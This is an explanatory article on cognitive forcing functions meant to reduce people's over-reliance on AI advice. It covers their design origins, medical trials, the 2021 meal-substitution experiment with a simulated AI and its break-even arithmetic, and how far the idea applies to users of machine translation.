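# Cognitive forcing functions against over-reliance on AI suggestions, and whether they carry over to machine translation

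## What over-reliance, forcing functions and machine translation are

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure or piece of software that makes people reason about a decision as they make it. For example, a doctor may have to write down a diagnosis before the computer displays its own. Researchers have adopted the idea as a remedy for over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The remedy is hard to apply to machine translation, the automatic conversion of text from one language into another, because many users cannot read one of the two languages. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted that forcing functions had shown promise with other kinds of AI advice, but left open how to design one for translation.

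### Over-reliance and its opposite

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished "misuse" of automation, relying on it too much, from "disuse", relying on it too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces today's terms back to that distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

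Suppose an AI system looks at ten X-rays and reports for each one whether the bone is broken. It is right about eight and wrong about two. Since there are only two possibilities, a doctor who rejects a report gives the opposite answer.

| What the doctor does | Right reports rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong reports accepted (over-reliance) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
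| Rejects all ten | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 10 |
| Rejects both wrong reports and two right ones | 2 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Rejects only the two wrong reports | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 10 of 10 |

The doctor who accepts every suggestion scores 80% and catches none of the AI's errors. With a better system, right 95% of the time, the same doctor scores 95% and still catches none. Raees and Papangelis describe this as mere compliance, however good the results look. The suspicious doctor in the third row also scores 80%, so a hospital that looked only at scores could not tell this doctor from the first. An experiment on over-reliance therefore has to report separately on the cases where the AI was wrong and the cases where it was right. Both are needed because a clumsy remedy could make the first doctor as suspicious as the third and leave the patients no better off overall.

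Reliance also differs from trust in that it is observable behaviour rather than an attitude. The two often go together, but Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A traveller who needs a phone to translate at a foreign pharmacy may be in this position.

Some researchers use a stricter definition. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), over-reliance occurs only when a person starts with the correct answer, sees wrong advice and switches. This isolates the harm done by the advice, because it excludes people who were already wrong before they saw it. However, the experimenter must then collect each person's answer before showing the AI's, and making people answer first is itself one of the forcing functions that researchers want to test. The strict definition also assumes that the person can form an answer alone, and someone who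 knows no Korean can't translate a Korean letter. The looser definition, which counts accepting any wrong output as over-reliance, is therefore the workable one for translation. It is also the usual one, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026).

### From car keys to emergency departments

The term "forcing function" comes from engineering and design. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist, explained the idea to general readers in a book first published in 1988. The revised edition of *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) defines a forcing function as a physical constraint under which failure at one stage prevents the next step. For example, a car will not start without its key, or the card or phone that replaces it. An automatic transmission stays in Park until the driver presses the brake. A microwave oven shuts off when someone opens the door.

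Norman calls devices that enforce a sequence interlocks, and describes two related types of device. A lock-in keeps someone from stopping too early, like the message that appears when a user tries to close a document without saving it. A lockout keeps people away from danger. In some public buildings, a gate across the stairs at ground level stops people fleeing a fire from continuing into the basement.

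Norman acknowledges that people defeat these devices. The "dead man's switch" on a train or a lawnmower requires the operator to hold down a spring-loaded control, so that the machine stops if the operator collapses. Some operators tied the control down or put a heavy weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that require medium pressure, repeated presses or replies to queries. Norman advises designers to keep the nuisance small, because people will deliberately disable a safety feature that constantly gets in their way.

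The idea spread to medicine. A 2016 entry on the US patient-safety website PSNet, *The Design of Everyday Things*, recommends Norman's book as an introduction to the role of design in keeping patients safe. Pat Croskerry, a specialist in medical education at Dalhousie University in Canada, had already applied the term to clinicians' thinking. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in the emergency department, and that clinicians could learn to prevent them by monitoring their own reasoning. He described strategies at three levels, universal, generic and specific, and the specific ones dealt with known pitfalls in clinical reasoning.

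Norman's forcing function is a lock in the car, but Croskerry's depends on the doctor's own resolve. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) puts both on a single scale of force. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by mistake. Explicit rules of the form "if this, then this" are weaker, and a gentle nudge is at the weak end. On this account, cognitive forcing strategies require clinicians to internalise a rule, such as always ruling out the worst case or looking for evidence against the first impression, and apply it deliberately. Nothing stops a tired doctor who forgets to do so.

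In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) changed forcing from something doctors do in their heads back to something built into the equipment. They use "cognitive forcing function" for any intervention at the time of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, that disrupts quick, habitual judgement and so gets the person to think analytically. They take this contrast between habitual and analytical thinking from dual-process theory. For AI advice they built three versions, in which the user decides first, waits for the advice, or has to ask for it.

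The microwave analogy is imperfect because an oven can detect whether its door is open, but an interface can't detect whether a person has thought. It can only require something observable, such as typing an answer, clicking a button or waiting thirty seconds. Experiments are needed to find out whether people think when they do these things.

### Warnings, explanations and training

In the X-ray example, where the AI reports that nothing is broken, a forcing function holds back that report until the doctor has entered a reading. Warnings, explanations and training don't require this step. The doctor can ignore a line under the report saying that AI can make mistakes, or an explanation such as a shaded patch on the image or a list of the features behind the verdict. A training course on the weaknesses of AI takes place at another time, away from the doctor's work.

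*Show me the evidence* groups remedies for over-reliance by purpose. Some, including forcing functions, push people to weigh the evidence for themselves. Others try to help people understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of how certain the model is. Buçinca and colleagues distinguish strategies by timing. Educational strategies try to improve a clinician's later decisions, whereas forcing functions act on the decision at hand.

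Some cases are hard to classify. Doctors learn Croskerry's 2003 strategies in a course and then apply them at the bedside, and Croskerry and colleagues say that their groups of remedies form a spectrum. An "Are you sure?" box is another doubtful case. It stops the user, so it is technically a forcing function, but a user who has clicked "yes" hundreds of times probably no longer reads it, and by then it is less effective than a good warning would be.

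*Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a system withheld translations that were probably flawed. Users disliked this and seemed to prefer warnings and guidance. Withholding a translation completely is a forcing function in Norman's sense, like removing potassium from a hospital ward, but it is hardly a *cognitive* one, since the user has no translation to think about.

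### Two kinds of translation error

A machine translation system turns a text in one language, the source, into a text in another, the target. Google Translate started in 2006 with statistical methods and moved to neural networks in 2016 (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). General-purpose chatbots now also translate. Some websites run machine translation in the background, so a reader may not realise that a machine produced the text.

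Specialists judge machine translations on fluency, which is how well formed the text is in the target language, and adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning survives. Xiao and colleagues prepared some translations with faults in fluency and others with faults in adequacy for an experiment in a museum in Washington, where visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to a lost item.

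One example of a fluency error is the translation of the Spanish sentence *Miré un instrumento de cuerda en una vitrina* ("I looked at a string instrument in a display case") as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". The English is clumsy, so a reader who knows no Spanish can tell that something has gone wrong. The reader can still work out that the speaker was near some musical instruments.

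One example of an adequacy error is the translation of *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The English is passable, but it leads the reader to a wall of sticky notes instead of the right place, a patch of floor covered in lettering near an elevator.

The two categories overlap. "Bristle" is a wrong word as well as an odd one, so the first sentence has lost some meaning too. For over-reliance, the important difference is whether a reader can notice the error in the target text. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, observe that people who use translation to understand foreign text can readily judge a translation's fluency but will not usually know its adequacy. They call a translation "misleading" when it reads well and means the wrong thing. They counted 434 misleading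 translations (0.99%) among 43,911 segments that competing systems produced for a translation conference in 2016.

That rate describes ten-year-old systems and should not be applied to current ones. The reasoning behind the count is less dated. Neural systems write more fluently than earlier ones, so a wrong translation can look just like a right one. Clumsy wording, the only clue for a reader who does not know the source language, has become rarer. The consequences can be serious. In October 2017, Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian man because of an inaccurate Facebook translation.

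### Four kinds of user

How much of this a person can check depends on which languages the person knows.

Some readers of machine translation do not know the source language, such as a tenant with a letter from a foreign landlord or someone browsing news from abroad. They can tell whether the translation reads well and makes sense in context, but not whether it matches the original.

The sender, by contrast, knows what the text should say but cannot read the translation. For example, a nurse who types discharge instructions in English and hands the patient a Vietnamese version, without knowing Vietnamese, would miss even a glaring fluency error. Senders therefore often translate the output back into their own language. This back-translation is one of several checking aids with their own research literature.

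A bilingual can compare the two texts directly but may still over-rely on the translation out of haste or habit. Forcing functions were meant for this kind of over-reliance, because the person has the knowledge and only needs to use it. Many people fall between the bilingual and the reader. They have some school Spanish, so they can check a few words, but they may overrate what that tells them.

Professional translators know both languages, have training, and usually specialise in a field such as law or medicine. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, stress that translators also have the advantage of a brief, the client's instructions on what the translation is for and who will read it. When translators work from machine output, their job is to check it and correct it by hand, which the trade calls post-editing.

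Professional translators are also a tiny minority of the people who use machine translation. Carpuat and colleagues repeat a 2021 estimate that 99.97% of users are not professionals. The estimate is rough. It compares about 333,000 professional translators worldwide with about a billion users, and generously assumes that every one of those translators works with machine output. Still, doubling the number of translators would only lower the figure to 99.93%. The figure of a billion users now looks conservative, since it was based largely on downloads of a single Google app. Yao reports that more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month, and that they translate around a trillion words.

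People use machine translation at work as well as when travelling. Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 workers in British public services, a third of whom had used machine translation on the job, mostly in health and social care. Few had formal training in it, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

The 99.97% figure is based on occupation, so it doesn't show how many of these people know both languages. It includes both a bilingual who runs a cousin's recipe through an app to save time and the nurse who cannot read the Vietnamese. If both had to stop for thirty seconds, the bilingual could use the time to reread the original, but the nurse still couldn't read the Vietnamese.

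## Why an interruption might make people think, and what trials with doctors found

Whether a forcing function works depends on why someone would otherwise have accepted the wrong answer, and researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is habit, and another is that checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. The person may also not know enough to find the error, in which case a pause won't help, however long it is.

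### Habit

Buçinca and colleagues based their forcing functions on dual-process theory, which holds that people reason in two ways. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes one as fast, effortless and largely unconscious, working by recognising patterns, and the other as slow and deliberate, working by applying rules. Psychologists usually call them System 1 and System 2. In a diagnosis, System 1 comes up with a hypothesis and System 2 verifies it. Fast thinking can be very good. For example, radiologists have detected abnormalities in medical images with around 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second.

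Suppose an AI system reports that a wrist is not broken. A busy doctor glances at the X-ray, misses a hairline fracture and moves on. The doctor knows what such a fracture looks like and would have spotted it on a second look, which a forcing function would have prompted. If habit is the problem, almost any interruption should help, as long as it starts the slower kind of reasoning. Experienced people in a hurry should benefit most, because they have both the knowledge and the habit.

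However, slower reasoning can also go wrong. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates two biases that a suggestion could cause. Anchoring means staying too close to the first idea, and a delay or a requirement to consider several hypotheses may be enough to reduce it. Confirmation bias means giving more weight to evidence that fits what one believes, and reducing it often requires more demanding remedies, such as deliberately looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A doctor who has to wait thirty seconds after seeing the AI's report could spend that time looking for reasons to agree with it.

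### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, object to treating over-reliance as an inevitable flaw of the human mind. People can resist a computer's suggestions when the outcome matters to them. For example, they rarely pick a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the benefit, often without noticing. Accepting takes almost no effort, so they tend to accept unless checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences.

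The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers in the United States, most of whom had to solve a series of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests had scored 83.5%, so there was little to gain from deferring to it. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it by eye could catch the mistake.

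In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. Without the highlighted route, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in small ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50) but made no detectable difference in small or medium ones. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort involved. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking the highlighted route, but in a large maze the route saves a lot of work.

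The next two experiments changed how hard the explanation was to use. The researchers gave 170 new participants the route in words ("left, up, right, up") and had them trace it on the maze themselves. These people over-relied more than those who had seen the highlighted line, and about as much as those who had no explanation. Another 31 people got explanations that made the mistake hard to miss. For 16, the line stopped when it hit a wall, and for the other 15, it turned blue from that point on. None of the 15 who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. That group is very small, but the result counts against the idea that some over-reliance will always remain.

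In a fourth experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or fifty cents for each correct maze, and they over-relied less when the bonus was larger. A fifth experiment measured how much people valued easier checking. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and working with an added explanation for fewer credits, while the software adjusted the lower amount until they had no preference. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

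The researchers also measured Need for Cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They expected the explanation to matter less to people who score high on it, but found no such pattern in the large mazes. They suggest that these mazes may have been so hard that even people who like thinking gave up and accepted the suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. That is plausible for a delay, since accepting a suggestion blindly no longer saves time. But once the delay is over, accepting still takes one click and checking is as much work as before. A good checking aid reduces that work, so if effort is the problem, it should do better than a delay. The five maze experiments make this prediction reasonable but did not test it, because none of them included a forcing function.

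The highlighted route is also an unusually good explanation, because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. A shaded patch on an X-ray may show which part of the image influenced the system, but it doesn't show whether the bone is broken. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many real explanations are of this weaker kind.

### Missing knowledge

Both of these explanations assume that people could find the error if they tried. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, dispute this for diagnosis. Geoffrey Norman, a medical education researcher at McMaster University in Canada, has long doubted that biases in System 1 cause most diagnostic errors and that slow analysis corrects them. He and his co-authors argue that errors come from both fast and slow reasoning, and that both kinds stem from a lack of access to the right knowledge.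 A student who has never heard of a disease will not think of it, however long they take. A forcing function is useless to that student, and may do harm if being made to think again leads them to abandon a correct answer.

"Lack of access" is slightly broader than ignorance. A doctor may have learned about a disease years ago but fail to recall it at the bedside. A step that prompts recall could still help, although a delay alone might not.

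Norman's group made its case in *Academic Medicine* in 2017, and Croskerry, who had introduced cognitive forcing to medicine, disputed it there. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2017) answered him and two other correspondents in *In Reply to Croskerry and to Patel and Bergl*. The opposing view is still common in teaching. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a lecture for new emergency doctors, starts from the premise that medical errors come largely from faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge. Ginsburg describes the research on bias training as mixed but tending to show a benefit.

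Defenders of this view often cite large figures. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), for example, says that the cognitive side of diagnosis may contribute to up to 70% of medical errors. That figure doesn't separate bias from lack of knowledge, since a doctor who has never learned to recognise a disease has arguably made a cognitive error too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. If that is right, a forcing function could prevent some of these errors but would not prevent many others.

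### Weighing the gains against the losses

A forcing function can help with some cases and hurt with others, so its overall value depends on how often the AI is wrong. Three quantities are enough to work this out. Let e be the share of the AI's suggestions that are wrong. Let g be the accuracy gained on wrong suggestions, meaning how much the forcing function raises the share of correct final answers in those cases. Let l be the accuracy lost on right suggestions, meaning how much it lowers that share in the remaining cases. Then:

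net effect = e·g − (1 − e)·l

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system reports on 100 X-rays and gets 20 wrong, so e is 0.20. When the report is wrong, the forcing function raises doctors' accuracy from 40% to 70%, so g is 0.30. That is 6 more correct answers out of 20. When the report is right, the forcing function lowers their accuracy from 95% to 90% because some doctors abandon a correct answer, so l is 0.05. That is 4 fewer correct answers out of 80. Overall, the doctors give 2 more correct answers per 100 X-rays.

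The gains and losses cancel out when e·g equals (1 − e)·l, and solving for e gives the break-even point:

e = l / (g + l)

With these numbers, the forcing function makes the results worse if the AI is wrong in fewer than about one in seven suggestions (0.05 / 0.35).

| Share of suggestions that are wrong (e) | Correct answers gained per 100 | Correct answers lost per 100 | Net effect per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
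| 20% | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4.75 | −3.25 |

The doctors and the forcing function are the same in every row. If a hospital replaced its AI system with a much better one, a forcing function that had been useful could therefore start to cause mistakes.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose missing one of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as spoiling one of its correct reports. Then g is multiplied by ten, and the break-even point drops to 0.05 / 3.05, or about 1.6%. At an error rate of 5%, the forcing function would then be well worth having. The formula also leaves out the doctor's time and assumes g stays the same as the AI improves. But g might shrink, because people who haven't seen a mistake for months may stop looking for one.

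When a task has more than two possible answers, people who reject a wrong suggestion can still answer incorrectly. Someone who rejects one of four maze exits, for example, still has to pick the right one from the other three. A forcing function can therefore reduce over-reliance considerably but add much less to the number of correct answers, and g measures only the correct answers.

If people accept wrong suggestions because they lack knowledge, g is zero. The forcing function then can't improve accuracy at any error rate, and if l is above zero, it lowers accuracy on the cases where the AI is right. Measuring g and l requires experiments with AI advice, such as the one Buçinca and colleagues ran in 2021.

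### Teaching doctors to stop themselves

Researchers tried forcing strategies on doctors and medical students well before they tried them on users of AI. They typically write cases in which a wrong diagnosis is tempting, so the doctor has to resist a first impression. Because nobody gives the doctor a wrong suggestion, these trials only indirectly test how the strategies would work with AI advice, though the same three explanations apply.

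Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested the kind of training Croskerry had recommended. The participants were 191 senior medical students at McMaster doing four weeks of emergency medicine. In the first week, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases and practised ways to counter them. The biases were the tendency to stop looking after finding one problem and the tendency to choose a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. The other 46 students had free study time instead.

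More than three weeks later, all of the students took a computer-based exam that included six test cases:

- Two cases had a second problem that was easy to miss, such as a dislocated finger joint on an X-ray that also showed a broken hand.
- Two cases looked like a common condition but were something rarer, such as a lung abscess that students could mistake for pneumonia.
- Two cases had only one problem, to find out whether the training made students see things that weren't there.

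The seminar made no detectable difference. In cases with two problems, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second one, and of those who looked, 54% and 48% got it right. In cases with a rarer condition, 45% of each group found it. In cases with only one problem, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second problem that did not exist, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

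Students in both groups reported a second problem more often when there was none than when there was one. This looks more like difficulty in reading X-rays and heart tracings than a habit of stopping too early, and a seminar on bias does nothing to fix that difficulty. Sherbino and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure. Beginners may already reason slowly because they have few patterns to recognise, so they have no fast habit to interrupt. In that case experienced doctors might benefit more, but the trial included none.

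The trial has obvious weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole rotations to the seminar instead of randomising students, and a change in the curriculum cut short recruitment of the comparison group. That group was so small that the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The trial also tested only whether students remembered a single lesson three weeks later, with nothing in the exam itself to make them stop.

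Other training has done better. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins on the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children. Mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to provoke those errors. They were working professionals, not students, so the result fits the suggestion that people need some expertise before such strategies can help them.

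### Making doctors stop

In the trial closest to a forcing function in an AI interface, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) built the interruption into the software. Medical students and doctors in Britain, Ireland and North America worked through ten online cases, each designed to provoke a particular bias. The software randomly assigned them to solve the cases with or without a checklist. Those with the checklist had to complete it on screen after each case before moving on. Its prompts spelled SLOW, with S for "Sure?", L for "look", "lacking" and "link", O for considering the opposite, and W for the worst-case scenario.

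The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right, and the other group got 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 cases worse with the checklist to 0.45 cases better. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for an improvement of about one case in ten, which is outside this interval.

This is limited evidence. About 300 people took part, but most gave up after a question or two or typed nonsense. Only about 75 gave usable answers, and the researchers had calculated that they needed 168. Those who finished may not be typical of doctors in general.

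It is also unclear whether the checklist made anyone think. Participants who had to use it spent an average of 24.5 minutes on the cases, against 22.7 minutes for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the boxes. The researchers had also put a running timer on the screen to create a sense of urgency, even though the checklist was meant to slow people down.

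In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors talked through the same cases aloud, 15 of them with the checklist. They liked it, and the researchers had the impression that it improved participants' thinking and made their plans for the patient safer, even when the diagnosis was no more accurate. Having an interviewer in the room may have made people take the prompts more seriously than they did alone at a computer. People may also enjoy feeling thoughtful whether or not it improves their answers.

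Even when people do slow down, they may not do better. Norman, Sherbino and Dore (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, asked some trainee doctors to be careful, thorough and reflective with a set of written cases, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group took 30% more time per case but was no more accurate. The SLOW trial could have failed because nobody slowed down, but slowing people down is evidently not enough. This counts against the simplest version of the habit explanation, in which extra time alone lets slower reasoning catch the errors.

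### Sending doctors back to the evidence

The most useful overview of such trials is a 2016 systematic review by Kathryn Lambe and three colleagues. A fuller version appears in Lambe's 2018 doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors*. That version covers 28 studies with 2,732 participants, most of them students or junior doctors. Only three of the studies fall under cognitive forcing strategies, and all three were small.

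In one of these, Regehr and colleagues had 32 first-year trainees argue for alternative diagnoses of skin conditions instead of accepting their first impression, but this made no significant difference. In another, by Feyzi-Behnagh and colleagues, 31 trainees reviewed their own decisions on practice cases. Their diagnoses improved, and those who had considered alternatives also became better at judging how confident to be.

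In the most interesting of the three studies, Arzy and colleagues gave 51 experienced doctors cases that contained a misleading detail. Warning the doctors in advance that there might be one had no effect. Errors fell when the doctors had to name the detail that had influenced them most, remove it, and diagnose the case again. Diagnosing a case without its main clue requires a new line of thought, which reading a warning does not. The study was small, but it supports the idea that a required step can reduce errors even when a warning doesn't.

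The best results in Lambe's review came from guided reflection. The doctor gives a first diagnosis, goes back to the case, and lists the findings for and against it. The doctor then does the same for some alternatives, ranks them all, and chooses a final diagnosis. Across the studies that Lambe pooled, guided reflection raised diagnostic accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation (0.365, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.175 to 0.554), which counts as a small effect.

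Largely the same team ran four of the five guided-reflection studies, so Lambe called for other groups to repeat them. Lambe's own attempt, published as *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, compared a short and a long version of the procedure among senior medical students. It found no effect on accuracy, and the students seldom changed their minds after reflecting.

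Differences in knowledge could explain part of this. In an experiment by Mamede and colleagues that Lambe reviewed, careful deliberation improved trainee doctors' diagnoses of complex cases, but not medical students'. In another study from the review, Shimizu and colleagues gave students either a checklist for spotting biases in their own thinking or a list of diagnoses to consider. Only the list of diagnoses made them more accurate, which is what one would expect if their main problem was failing to think of the right disease.

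Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Lambe found only one study that tested its intervention in a working hospital, and it measured how many diagnoses doctors considered and how many tests they ordered, not whether their diagnoses were correct. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes the same limitation in research on doctors' thinking generally. Doctors on a real ward have other patients waiting, which might make a forcing function both more necessary and more tempting to skip.

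In another study from Lambe's review, Sibbald and colleagues had 191 trainee doctors examine a simulator that imitates the signs of heart and lung disease, make a diagnosis, and then verify it with a checklist. About half could re-examine the simulator while using the checklist, and the rest had to work from memory. The checklist improved accuracy only for those who could re-examine the simulator. A user who can't read the source text is in much the same position as the trainees who worked from memory, because they can't check the translation against the original.

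## The 2021 experiment that tested forcing functions with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing functions with more usual ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. In a quarter of cases they gave people wrong advice on purpose, which the researchers in the trials with doctors did not do.

### The task and the simulated AI

Judges and clinicians are hard to recruit for experiments, so the researchers chose a task that anyone could attempt. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, each from a list of about ten items. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

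The researchers scored the choice of which ingredient to remove separately from the full decision, which was correct only if the replacement was also the best one available. They ranked replacements by the percentage of carbohydrates saved and by flavour similarity, which is the number of flavour molecules two ingredients share divided by the number found in either. Nobody can work out flavour similarity by eye, so the choice of ingredient to remove is the fairer test of whether people noticed the AI's mistakes.

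The researchers simulated the AI, scripting its suggestions to control how often it was wrong and in what way. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was always low in carbohydrates.

Suppose the plate holds rice, chicken and broccoli, but the AI misses the rice and recommends replacing the broccoli. An attentive person could catch the mistake because the display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the rice visible in the photograph would be missing from that list.

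### Six designs

The researchers compared six ways of doing the task:

- **No AI:** participants had only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's advice appeared together with the photograph. It consisted of the recognised ingredients and the four best replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity.
- **Uncertainty:** this was the same, except that a line stating the AI's confidence as a percentage appeared whenever the AI was unsure.
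- **On demand:** the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Decide first:** participants made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers had a different reason for expecting each forcing function to work. People who ask for advice might take more interest in it. People who have already answered might want to know why the AI disagrees. People who have to wait for the advice might form their own view and then check the advice against it.

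Some later accounts get these designs wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a checklist, or a timer that stops people answering too quickly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the experiment made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Participants weren't given a checklist or asked to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, and the 30-second delay held back the AI's advice, not the participant's answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it helps to make people argue against a suggestion, as some of the trials with doctors tried to do.

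All three forcing functions used the same explanation as the plain explanation design, so any improvement over that design came from when and how the advice appeared, not from additional information. Jessica (2022), in the statistics blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, argues that such experiments are best used to estimate how much people improve just by paying attention. A researcher with an elaborate new explanation should then have to beat that estimate.

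### Who took part

The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong about three of the other twelve. Participants earned $2.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each of three batches earned a $3 bonus.

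The researchers excluded 49 people who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen to remove something that wasn't on the plate. They excluded another 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, which left 199 participants.

### When the AI was wrong

Participants found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when they saw a wrong explanation from the start, compared with 27% with a forcing function and 49% with no AI. All these differences were statistically significant.

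People could find the right ingredient by themselves about half the time (49%), but they rarely did after seeing a wrong suggestion (8%). That gap of 41 percentage points represents knowledge that people had but didn't use. The forcing functions recovered 19 of those points.

Over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient fell from 64% with explanations to 48% with forcing functions. People rejected the AI's ingredient but picked another wrong one about equally often in both conditions (27% and 26%). Almost all of the drop in over-reliance therefore became correct answers, which is not guaranteed in a task with ten options.

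The results for the full decision were weaker. When the AI was wrong, participants got both choices right 3% of the time with explanations, 9% with forcing functions and 18% with no AI. These differences were also significant, but the drop in over-reliance, from 30% with explanations to 26% with forcing functions, was not. Over-reliance was lower here than for the ingredient choice alone because someone who removed the AI's wrong ingredient but chose a different replacement did not count as following the AI. The finding that forcing functions reduced over-reliance comes only from the choice of which ingredient to remove.

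The researchers had also predicted that forcing functions would improve accuracy over all the meals, but they found no significant difference. Participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing functions, and they got the full decision right 35% and 33% of the time. Participants did better with both kinds of design than with no AI (42% for the ingredient and 17% for the full decision), but someone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time.

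The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another either, but this does not mean that they work equally well. The paper reports 663 decisions in which people saw a wrong suggestion. Each block had three of these, and five designs used the AI, so each design had about 44 people on average. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, for example between waiting and deciding first.

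### What forcing cost when the AI was right

If forcing functions helped so much with wrong suggestions but left the total unchanged, they must have done some harm with right ones. The paper's tables do not give accuracy for those cases separately, but it follows roughly from the other figures. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so:

accuracy over all cases = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI was right + 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong

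Solving for accuracy when the AI was right gives:

- explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72
- forcing functions: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

These are estimates from rounded averages, not results that Buçinca and colleagues report. The same goes for everything calculated from them below.

| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
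| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct over all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

In the net-effect formula, the gain on wrong suggestions (g) was about 0.19 and the loss on right ones (l) about 0.05. The break-even error rate is therefore 0.05 / (0.19 + 0.05), or about 21%. The AI in the experiment was wrong 25% of the time, only slightly above that rate, which is why the totals were almost equal. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time and g and l stayed the same, forcing functions would reduce correct answers by about 2.6 per 100.

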